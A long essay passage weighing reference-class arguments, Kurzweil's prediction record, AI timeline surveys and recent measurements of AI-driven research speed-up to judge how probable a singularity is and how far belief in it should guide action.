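Yudkowsky was the first to reply to taw in the thread. He jokingly put taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero and said it was taw's turn in a game he called reference class tennis. A commenter called cousin_it pointed out that a person can doubt that a singularity will occur without believing that everything will stay the same.

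His serious answer was *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010). He wrote that if he had to choose a reference class for self-improving AI, it would contain the origin of life and the point at which human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. Anyone who had expected things to go on roughly as usual would have been badly wrong both times. But he didn't think much of this argument either. If one AI gets far ahead of everyone, people will say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled the start of farming, and if nothing happens, they will compare it to the prophecies of Daniel. People can find a class to fit any outcome once it has happened, so the classes are little use for prediction.

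Yudkowsky thought the outside view, which forecasts from how similar cases turned out, owed its reputation to much easier problems. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only named a date expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before, which is also when they said they usually finished. A forecaster who asks such students about last time and ignores their plans will do well, because each new essay is much like the earlier ones. Hanson had only a handful of transitions to forecast from, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that brains, farms and self-improving software were similar in that way.

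He had made a similar point in June 2008, soon after Hanson's post, in *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue with Plato. Plato argues that sleep follows waking and waking follows sleep, so life must follow death in the same way. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and stays out. Neither man can show the other which resemblance matters if both claim the outside view, but they can at least look for evidence if they argue about what happens inside a living body.

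Hanson replied in the comments on the 2010 post that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He wrote that inside and outside views differ by degree, because everyone reasons with abstractions, such as "growth" or "intelligence", and should ask how well each has worked before. In his opinion, economists had tested their abstractions more thoroughly than Yudkowsky had tested "self-improving". A book by Hanson and Yudkowsky collects their many other posts on how AI would develop and the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

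*Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that anyone who groups AI with farming and industry has already done some causal reasoning. Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum supports this. Hanson couldn't tell from past growth rates alone that AI would bring the next jump, so his argument, though good, takes an inside view. He ruled out energy, transport and even nanotechnology because each affects only a small part of a modern economy, and settled on machines that do human work because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

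Yudkowsky ends the dialogue with a strong point from Plato. Plato says that two people who argue about inner causes may find it easier to agree, but may agree on something foolish. People with detailed theories of how minds work have often been wrong about when machines would have minds.

### Why reference classes work

Roko asked in a comment on taw's post why forecasting from similar cases works at all. He answered that things which look alike often share hidden features too, and that these features determine what happens to them. For example, the same habit of putting work off delays the students' essays every term. The past dates reflect that habit, so a forecast based only on those dates still accounts for it, even if the forecaster doesn't know about it.

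On this explanation, a class is good to the extent that its members share the causes that matter. Failed prophecies and belief in a singularity share some of them, such as people's wish to live in important times and their habit of repeating exciting stories, so the failures are relevant. But the prophecies failed mainly because no god or flying saucer came, and that has no bearing on whether a machine can design a better machine. So taw's class is fairly useful for judging how reliable enthusiastic believers are, but of little use for predicting what computers will do.

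Roko added that a simple boundary for the class protects forecasters from fooling themselves. Cryonics looks hopeless when grouped with things people believed would make them live forever, and much better when grouped with medical procedures that have a scientific theory behind them. The second description sounds more relevant, but an advocate can always add details until only the successes remain. Another commenter, Rolf Andreassen, proposed a class of techniques that rescue people from what doctors once considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants and resuscitation. He then criticized this class because all his examples involved the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain.

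But simple boundaries tend to be broad, and the broader a class is, the less its members have in common. One commenter therefore suggested asking how hard a class is to vary. If someone can redraw the boundary to get a different answer, and has no independent reason to draw it in one place, the class adds little to the opinion they started with. By this test, "beliefs in the coming of a new world" is a poor class, since taw needed the word "sudden" to keep the Industrial Revolution out. Yudkowsky's class of two is worse. Hanson's is better because other people collected the growth rates for other purposes, but his answer still changes by a factor of thousands depending on the unit of time.

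A useful reference class must also be able to include successes. The commenter michaelsullivan observed that before a new technology arrives, attempts to do what it does have either never been made or always failed. If that record were decisive, it would rule out every invention in advance, including the aeroplane in 1902. Someone else asked whether the same reasoning would mean taking perpetual motion machines seriously. It wouldn't, because knowledge of the causes distinguishes the two cases even though their records of failure were the same. Physicists have good reasons to think perpetual motion impossible, while birds had already shown that things heavier than air can fly.

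### Visitors in funny robes

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, applied the outside view to the believers themselves in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words. He described strangers in robes and beads who come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if you talked to them for an hour and couldn't fault their case, he argued, you should shut the door, because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, which you recognize as signs of a cult. He saw similar signs among people who feared superintelligence: belief in a godlike being and several routes to immortality, great urgency, and requests for money.

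Cegłowski's best reason for refusing to hear an argument out is that some people are too easy to persuade. He used to drive home at night listening to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists, and would pull over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man found every alternative history he read convincing, and then found each rebuttal convincing too. If a reader is convinced by arguments whether or not their claims are true, his being convinced is no evidence for him, and that includes being convinced by Cegłowski's talk.

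Cegłowski began with an example in which the inside view worked. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They had no earlier atomic explosion to compare it with, so they calculated the answer from nuclear physics, and they were right. He thought they could do this because they understood the relevant laws, whereas we know about as much about minds as alchemists knew about matter. This is a fair reason to distrust detailed stories about superintelligence, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that it won't happen.

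The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) agrees that an idea's resemblance to crank theories is evidence against it, but argues that people should give this less weight once they have examined the arguments. After a good examination, the resemblance tells them little more about whether the idea is true. This reply works only if people examine the arguments well, and Cegłowski worried that clever people are bad at judging these particular arguments. MIRI answered him partly by listing respected researchers who took the subject seriously, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, which is reasonable but is also an argument from appearances.

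MIRI also objected that Cegłowski's method rejects unusual claims whether they are true or false. Suppose the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives. Almost nobody in history could have said this truthfully, so someone relying on the outside view would have dismissed him along with the cranks. The objection is correct, but a stranger who knew nothing about wheat would still have been right to doubt Borlaug at first. The example shows why the stranger should then have examined his work on wheat.

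A group's strangeness therefore justifies lowering one's estimate once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group with a false prophecy is four times as likely to look like a cult as a group with a true one. Someone who gave the prophecy a 10 per cent chance of being true would drop to just under 3 per cent on learning that the group looked like a cult. Dividing the odds by four again for each of the beads, the compound and the speaking in unison would leave about 0.04 per cent. That would be a mistake, because these are all signs that the group looks like a cult, which has already been counted. Someone who started from the record of failed prophecies has probably taken this into account already, since most of those prophets looked odd too.

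### From fifty failures to a probability

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a record of successes and failures into a probability for the next case:

probability of success = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After 50 failures in 50 cases, it gives a chance of 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent, that the next case will succeed. So even if taw was right that such beliefs have never come true, the estimate for the next one is low but above zero.

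Specific evidence can raise or lower this figure. If what we know about computers has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a singularity, the odds of 1 to 51 become 20 to 51, and the probability rises to about 28 per cent.

The result changes a lot with the class and with the ratio:

| Past cases | No further evidence | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, all failures | 8.3% | 31% | 65% | 90% |
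| 50, all failures | 1.9% | 9% | 28% | 66% |
| 50, with one success | 3.8% | 17% | 44% | 80% |
| 500, all failures | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 17% |

At a likelihood ratio of 20, counting one of the fifty cases as a success, perhaps the Industrial Revolution, raises the probability from 28 to 44 per cent. Ten times as many failures, with no successes, would lower it to 4 per cent. Two people who agree completely about the evidence from computers can therefore reach very different probabilities because one of them knows of more failed predictions, such as those of medieval prophets.

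Those prophets' failures may deserve less weight. In the thread, taw acknowledged that the chance of an unprecedented event depends on the size of the sample, and that past cases are almost never close to independent. If 500 preachers all took their forecasts from the books of Daniel and Revelation, their failures should count as closer to one case than to 500. Counting traditions instead of preachers might leave ten or twenty cases, which would make the first row of the table more accurate than the last.

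Believers can cheat in the other direction by using the same fact twice. Someone might put belief in a singularity in the class of forecasts that have a plausible mechanism, which is small and includes some successes. Having used the mechanism to choose the class, they can't also use it to adjust the result by counting it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20.

The ratio is also a matter of judgement, and the table gives no basis for using 20. A person who finds Good's argument exciting may set it at 100, and one who agrees with Thorstad may set it at 2, which gives a probability of less than 4 per cent after 50 failures. The calculation is still useful because it shows which number they disagree about.

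### What each side has to concede

Sceptics who rely on taw's record have to give up both the probability of zero and the idea that the record makes the arguments irrelevant. They should also tell believers what evidence would change their minds. A sceptic who would still say 2 per cent after watching machines do most of the research that improves them is using the outside view as an excuse to ignore evidence rather than as a starting point.

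Hanson's reference class contains very few cases, and he needed an inside view to connect it with AI at all. He largely concedes this, writing in IEEE Spectrum that people would be foolish to confidently expect all the patterns to continue, but also foolish to ignore them. His growth figures are a good answer to anyone who says that nothing like a singularity has ever happened, but they are too few to support a date.

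Believers have to concede more than Yudkowsky's joke about tennis suggests. Someone who refuses to choose a reference class still has to choose a starting probability, and most people who said their own case was unlike all the others were wrong. MIRI accepts that people should start out thinking it unlikely that they live at a pivotal time. Yudkowsky himself wrote that causal reasoning about self-improving AI supports only "weak, vague predictions". Such a forecast can be worth taking seriously at a probability of 28 or 60 per cent, but it doesn't justify near-certainty, still less naming a year.

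## What the record of predictions and of AI progress shows

Past failures give a starting probability, which evidence about computers should then raise or lower. For this to work, believers and sceptics must say beforehand which observations would count for a singularity and which against it. Few have tried, but the LessWrong member who answered rwallace listed what would count against each possible advantage of digital minds, and Vinge described in 2007 how a world without a singularity would look.

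### What could count against a singularity

Some of the observations on the LessWrong list are impossible to make. One is that the brain's algorithms are already perfect, which would rule out any advantage from better ones. Researchers could refute this by finding a better algorithm, but they could not confirm it by studying brains.

Limits on raw processing power are easier to check. Erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Rwallace estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts, each involving several bits, and concluded that the brain is not very far from this limit. But if an operation erases five bits, a machine at the limit could do about 1,400 times as many operations on the same power, and a data centre can draw millions of times more power than a brain. Practical machines would lose some of this advantage to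 error correction and communication, as rwallace said, but his figures still allow for a mind much faster than the brain.

People can also test how much it helps to copy an AI system. Rwallace cited an argument by Matt Mahoney that part of the knowledge needed for any job is specific to that job, so a copied expert would still have to learn it. An experimenter could give the same research project to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand copies. If the thousand did little better than the ten, copying would be a much smaller advantage than believers expect.

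Another participant complained that the list put the burden on sceptics to disprove a rapid takeover. He thought computing power was mostly irrelevant, and that believers had to show that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, could greatly speed up discovery. Whether it can is the right question to ask about Good's argument. Around 2011, nobody could answer it by observation, because AI systems did almost none of the research that improved them.

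*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) gives a more useful list because each sign leads to the next. In its "Age of Failed Dreams", people never work out how to write the software. Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for better chips then falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends although physics would allow it to continue. Data storage, which has a simple and regular structure, is the last to stagnate. People are left with superb entertainment and huge databases that they cannot properly use, and by 2040 the Singularity has still not happened.

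The first events in this chain have not happened. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) claims that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is the company's own figure, but even a much lower one would be hard to reconcile with Vinge's scenario, in which human engineers continue to write the software. Demand for chips has not collapsed either, as OpenAI's deal with Nvidia shows. However, Vinge described only one way a singularity could fail to happen. AI could also become very useful and then improve slowly, which is roughly what Walsh expected.

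The signs of an approaching singularity that Vinge listed in 1993 are weaker evidence. He expected machines to take over increasingly high-level jobs and ideas to spread faster. He thought radical ideas had once taken decades to catch on and by then took about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. Better computers and networks would cause both changes with or without a singularity, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

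In 1993 Vinge said that a levelling off of hardware in the early 2000s would be a sign of failure. Whether this happened depends on what one measures. The speed of a single chain of computation did level off, as rwallace pointed out, but manufacturers put more processors to work in parallel and the price of computing kept falling. Naming the measure beforehand would have prevented anyone from picking the result they preferred. In 2007 Vinge called the Singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, so his forecast would not be wrong if a nuclear war prevented it.

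### Dates that have passed

I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, but this one failure is weak evidence of poor judgement, because a forecaster who gives an event a 55 per cent chance should expect to be wrong 45 per cent of the time. Dan Clemmensen's failure was worse, because he had called a singularity almost certain to happen before 2015.

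Vinge's 1993 essay predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was not superhuman in general, so a strict judge would call the forecast false, though a lenient one could say that the methods behind GPT-4 are the means Vinge had in mind. Nobody will know whether the lenient reading is right until someone uses those methods to build a superhuman machine or gives up trying. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence itself to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a range with about four years left.

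Yudkowsky's early dates are harder to score. 2005 was only a target, and his five-year forecast assumed a Manhattan Project-style effort that never took place, so that forecast counts neither for nor against him.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains well over a hundred statements about life in 2009 and about as many about 2019. He graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct. Together, these gave him a success rate of 94 per cent.

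Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the predictions into 172 statements, to be graded on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, making 531 assessments. A second group worked separately through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points. Under the rules in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, a prediction for 2009 counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Graders were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements, but they were also not to mark him down for obvious predictions.

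Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results, which were much worse:

| Graders | Statements | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | about 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 171 | 30% | about 13% | 57% |
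| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own grade is clearly too high, but it is harder to say whether 42 per cent is good. Random guesses about technology would nearly all be false, so Armstrong considered even 30 per cent much better than chance. Luu's *Futurist predictions* scored several other futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3 per cent, but it used a different method, so the two scores are not directly comparable. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also concluded that Kurzweil had predicted surprisingly well but judged his own accuracy badly.

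The number of correct predictions can also mislead. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who marked the first prediction false and the second true gave him half marks, though only the first was bold. Carl Shulman noted that a forecaster could predict the continuation of Moore's law once or many times, for laptops, supercomputers and so on, and that these predictions would all succeed or fail together.

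Some predictions came true for reasons unrelated to Kurzweil's theory. He predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. One reader pointed out that both predictions were false in 2019 but came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for some time, but people had preferred to meet in person.

The graders unanimously rejected five of the predictions for 2019, all about virtual reality and three-dimensional images. Other commenters thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation, for instance, arrived close to the date he predicted. This pattern moderately supports the expectation of intelligent machines, but it is evidence against people merging with them on Kurzweil's schedule.

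Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he is right about what will happen but wrong about when. In one version of this defense, all his dates are ten years too early, and in another, change takes twice as long as he expects. The two are easy to tell apart, since his predictions for 2019 should mostly be true by 2029 in the first version and by 2039 in the second. In 2005 he predicted the Singularity for 2045, forty years ahead, so the first version moves it to 2055 and the second to 2085.

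### Is AI always twenty years away?

One forecaster's record may reflect luck or talent, so it helps to look at many. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the middle of any range and his own judgement for phrases like "within thirty years".

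Sceptics joke that AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. The data partly support them. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way. If people say "twenty years" whatever the state of the research, their predictions are not evidence about when AI will arrive, nor are they evidence that it never will.

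Armstrong and Sotala also tested what Kevin Kelly of *Wired* had called the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each person's expected death, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that range.

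There was even less support for the law in a later analysis. If the law were true, older people would predict much shorter times to AI than younger people. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the data, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, or practically zero. People may still hope that AI will save them, as Yudkowsky did, but that hope doesn't seem to affect when they expect it to arrive.

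The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was wrong. Their published data did not record who was an expert. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on unexplained expert opinion. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as an expert for some predictions and a non-expert for others. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala accepted the correction and noted that the error was found only because he and Armstrong had shared their data.

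The cluster remained after the correction. Armstrong regrouped the predictors and found that AI researchers, AGI researchers and futurists all tended to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead, while everyone else was more pessimistic. In predictions made after 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it is near, so the difference may reflect who enters the field more than what they learn there.

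The field's reputation for false promises also reflects selection, because it comes mostly from people who made public predictions, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to make them. AI Impacts found that researchers answering surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people who made public statements. The same seems to have been true fifty years ago. The six public predictions from before 1980 were all unusually early, but when Donald Michie surveyed 63 computer scientists in the 1970s, their answers were not much more optimistic than those of researchers today, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*.

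Armstrong and Sotala's deeper reason for distrusting all these dates was that experts forecast well when they get quick feedback, but nobody had ever built a human-level AI to learn from. They also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress by insight, which is harder to predict. A manager can estimate how long a video game will take to make, but no mathematician would name the year when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Predicting a date for AI from computing power assumes that only grind remains, and most forecasters who relied on Moore's law never argued for that assumption.

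### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Forecasters now get more feedback because AI systems do some of the work of AI research and people can measure how much. But the measurements are easy to misread because "recursive self-improvement" can mean two different things. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out that almost any technology helps to improve itself, as when people used early computers to design later ones. They reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that AI systems can speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training.

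Even with fully automated research, progress would slow down if each improvement added less research capacity than the next one required, which is what Thorstad expects.

The most direct measurement of automation comes from Anthropic, which said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the figure makes a product it sells look good, so an outside check would be valuable. The company also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

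These two findings fit together. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the time, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The index doesn't measure time, so this is only a rough guide. A low speed-up today is therefore consistent with the early stage of an intelligence explosion, but also with AI taking over the easy half of research and then getting no further.

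Independent evidence suggests where it might get stuck. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle anything, and the agents used a model that Anthropic has since surpassed. But they suggest that a system can do most of the work in a project and still lack the judgement needed to produce a worthwhile result.

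Other measurements track what AI systems can do, regardless of who improved them. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

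A shorter doubling time fits the prediction of an explosion, but it would have to keep getting shorter. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time. Because the measures differ, this doesn't prove that progress has slowed since January, but it gives no sign of further acceleration. METR may no longer be able to detect further acceleration, because it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by then.

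Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index, which shows the same pattern. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. An Epoch AI data insight of September 2026 reports that it has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore sped up once, around the time when companies began training models to reason at length, and has kept the new pace since. A steady rise on an index could still be exponential growth on some other scale, so it doesn't refute Good, but it is evidence against the view that the explosion is already visible in the data.

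Rising investment makes this evidence harder to interpret. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, Tom's Hardware (2026) describes how fast four companies are raising their investment, much of it in data centres. Cunningham and colleagues' definition requires acceleration without such growth in outside inputs. A fair test would hold chips and staff constant while the AI systems improved, and check whether progress sped up. No company is likely to do this on purpose, but a shortage of chips or electricity might create similar conditions.

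### What experts expect, and how sceptics have done

Surveys reach people who have no book or product to promote. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would exist, defining it as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI had arrived before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

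The experts are far less confident than Kurzweil, but their forecasts also count against the view that only cranks expect such machines. The survey covered AGI and not what comes after it, so someone can accept the experts' date and still reject the intelligence explosion. The Institute also says that recent results on standard tests suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

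Sceptics have made the same mistake for longer. Rwallace wrote that building a machine with even a noteworthy fraction of human intelligence was far beyond any human mind, and that communication between people was improving faster than AI and always had been. The second claim was reasonable then but is very hard to defend now. The Bringsjords' argument from a toddler's ability to outtalk every computer has also failed, as has Walsh's example of speech recognisers that did nothing for deep learning. Armstrong and Sotala open a section of their paper with a Boeing engineer who thought nobody would ever build a plane that held more than ten people.

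Other sceptical forecasts are still open. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Paul Allen thought it unlikely that anyone would build the equivalent of a brain by 2045. The roboticist Rodney Brooks set a good example in January 2018 by putting dates on a long list of predictions. His *Predictions scorecard* marks each as "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or not in his lifetime, which he takes to end after 2049. Brooks grades himself, as Kurzweil did, but these three forms leave less room for argument.

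Some believers now publish their changes of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs the past forecasts of two authors of a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers in 2018 implied a median of perhaps 2070 for human-level AI. A comment on the post's LessWrong version gives another author's median as 2032 in December 2024, 2031 the next April, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He moved it later partly because he had found errors in his model and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. A change of four years in seven months shows that any single date deserves little weight. But he moved his forecast in both directions and gave reasons each time, unlike a prophet who postpones the end of the world whenever the predicted day passes.

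### Immortality and the limit on foresight

None of these measurements directly show whether people will escape death, so anyone who believes in a singularity because they expect it to bring immortality needs separate evidence. A system that can do a day's programming may help biologists, but they still have to test treatments on bodies that age at the usual speed, and showing that a drug adds decades to life could take decades. Kurzweil's poor record on biology is another reason for caution.

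Vinge's limit on foresight is harder to test, because the evidence has to come from forecasts rather than machines. In 2007 he compared people imagining life after the Singularity to a flatworm imagining opera. Kurzweil's scores fell from 42 per cent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 per cent for twenty, which is the gradual fading that Hanson described in 1998, with no sign of a sudden limit. Testing for a sudden limit would require comparing forecasts of the same length made in different years. If the limit is approaching, two-year forecasts made in 2026 should be less accurate than those made in 2016, and those made in 2030 should be less accurate still. The experts' underestimates of recent progress are not good evidence for Vinge's limit, because the errors were consistently in one direction and people can correct for that.

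## How far the belief should govern action

Luke Muehlhauser was writing about the philosophy of religion when he read Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine. In a LessWrong post of November 2011, he recalled that it struck him as clearly true because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as science kept progressing. He decided that the philosophy of religion was no longer worth his time, and that he would be most useful working to reduce the risk from AI or earning money for people who did. He spent a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written, quit his job in Los Angeles, moved to Berkeley and ended up working for the Singularity Institute.

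Muehlhauser thought more people should let a new belief change the rest of what they believe and do. He was building on Will Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010), which names the singularity, cryonics and economic collapse among the ideas that deserve far more attention. Newsome called the opposite habit compartmentalisation, which means holding a belief without letting it affect one's other beliefs or conduct. His examples include a statistician who plays the lottery. Newsome later added a note saying he no longer endorsed the post.

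Even if Muehlhauser was right about the explosion, the case for his change of career also required that the explosion be dangerous, that people could make it safer by starting early, and that he be good at the work. If he gave the explosion an 80 per cent chance, and each of these three conditions a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be only 10 per cent. A person can therefore be fairly sure of a belief and still have good reason to doubt a plan based on it.

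One reader of his post saw a risk in making beliefs consistent at all. General relativity and quantum mechanics contradict each other, yet physicists keep both because each works well in its own field. Someone who dropped one to be consistent would understand the world less well.

### The case for compartments

Rwallace, who had called the Singularity a "parasite meme", thought Muehlhauser's story showed a safety mechanism failing. In a comment on Newsome's post, he argued that minds are divided into compartments like a warship's hull. Everyone holds some mistaken ideas, and keeping them apart limits the damage, just as a hull's compartments keep a single hole from sinking the ship. A man who believes he will go to heaven still takes penicillin when he has pneumonia. Rwallace contrasted him with a biochemist who wrote a book arguing that gradual evolution could not have produced the machinery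 of the cell. He thought the biochemist would have avoided this mistake by keeping his faith out of his work.

Another reader replied that compartments are a bad idea if small holes are common and nobody repairs them because only one compartment has flooded. Compartments can protect a false belief as well as the person who holds it. If people judged their religion by the standards of evidence they use to judge whether their car is working, many would give it up. By this reasoning, someone who connects a belief in the Singularity to everything else they know might drop the belief instead of changing careers. Rwallace saw merit in that and asked how people could learn to do it.

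Phil Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009) extends the argument to whole cultures. Goetz noticed that adult converts to a religion are often more zealous than people who grew up in it. He thought that religious communities gradually agree on which teachings their members can ignore, and that converts haven't learned this. Reasoning can have the same effect, because it may remove the blind spot that made a dangerous idea harmless without removing the idea. As evidence, he cited a study of 75 Muslim terrorists, more than half of whom had attended a Western college. But this doesn't show that college made them violent, since terrorist groups may prefer educated recruits. A commenter pointed out that converts are also a selected group, because changing religion takes some zeal.

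One of Goetz's own examples counts against him. Americans long believed that all people are equal, but large blind spots let them keep slaves and deny women the vote. The idea was good, and the blind spots did the harm. Compartments stop people from acting on good ideas as well as bad ones, so they are useful only if most of the ideas they contain are bad.

Scott Alexander thought that most persuasive strange ideas are bad. His experience with alternative histories, each convincing until he read the next rebuttal, taught him to ignore arguments in fields he knew little about and accept what the professors said. He called this attitude *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, and argued that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time. (The original version of 2013 carried a note saying that he was probably just describing compartmentalisation from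 another angle.)

Alexander admired doctors who ignore exciting new studies until repeated trials and reviews confirm them, since many turn out to be wrong. Medicine has institutions to run those trials and reviews, but nobody can run a trial of the singularity. The nearest equivalents are surveys of experts and measurements of AI progress, which leave room for a wide range of opinion. Alexander also admitted that his rule could not be for everyone, because people who follow arguments wherever they lead, though more likely to become terrorists or cranks, are the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

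### Fermi's ten per cent

Caution of this kind can also lead people to dismiss a justified warning. Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw early that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard and his colleague Isidor Rabi tried to interest Enrico Fermi, whose first response was "Nuts!" Fermi called the possibility of a chain reaction remote, and when Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

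Yudkowsky thought that even ten per cent was too low. No experiment had yet demonstrated a chain reaction, but known physics suggested that one would work, and it could fail only because of some undiscovered fact. He suspected that Fermi was playing the part of the sober sceptic, and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer, or about one in ten thousand if he had expected Rabi to object to one per cent too. Someone who habitually marked down every dramatic claim would have made the same mistake.

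This is a single case, and Yudkowsky chose it because the alarm turned out to be right. To judge the habit fairly, one would also have to count the false alarms it stopped. Szilard also had an advantage over believers in a singularity, because he and Fermi could test his idea in a laboratory within months.

### Working out the decision

A person deciding whether to act on a belief needs to know how probable it is, what they gain by acting if it is true, and what they lose if it is false. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, acting gains 100 if the belief is true and loses 10 if it is false. If the probability is p, the expected result is

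100p − 10(1 − p) = 110p − 10

The expected result is positive only when p is above 10/110, or about 9 per cent. At 5 per cent it is −4.5, so it is better not to act, even if a person considers a singularity a real possibility and the possible gain is ten times the possible loss. At 28 per cent, the figure obtained by combining fifty failed prophecies with a likelihood ratio of 20, the expected result is 20.8, so a person can think a singularity unlikely and still be right to act.

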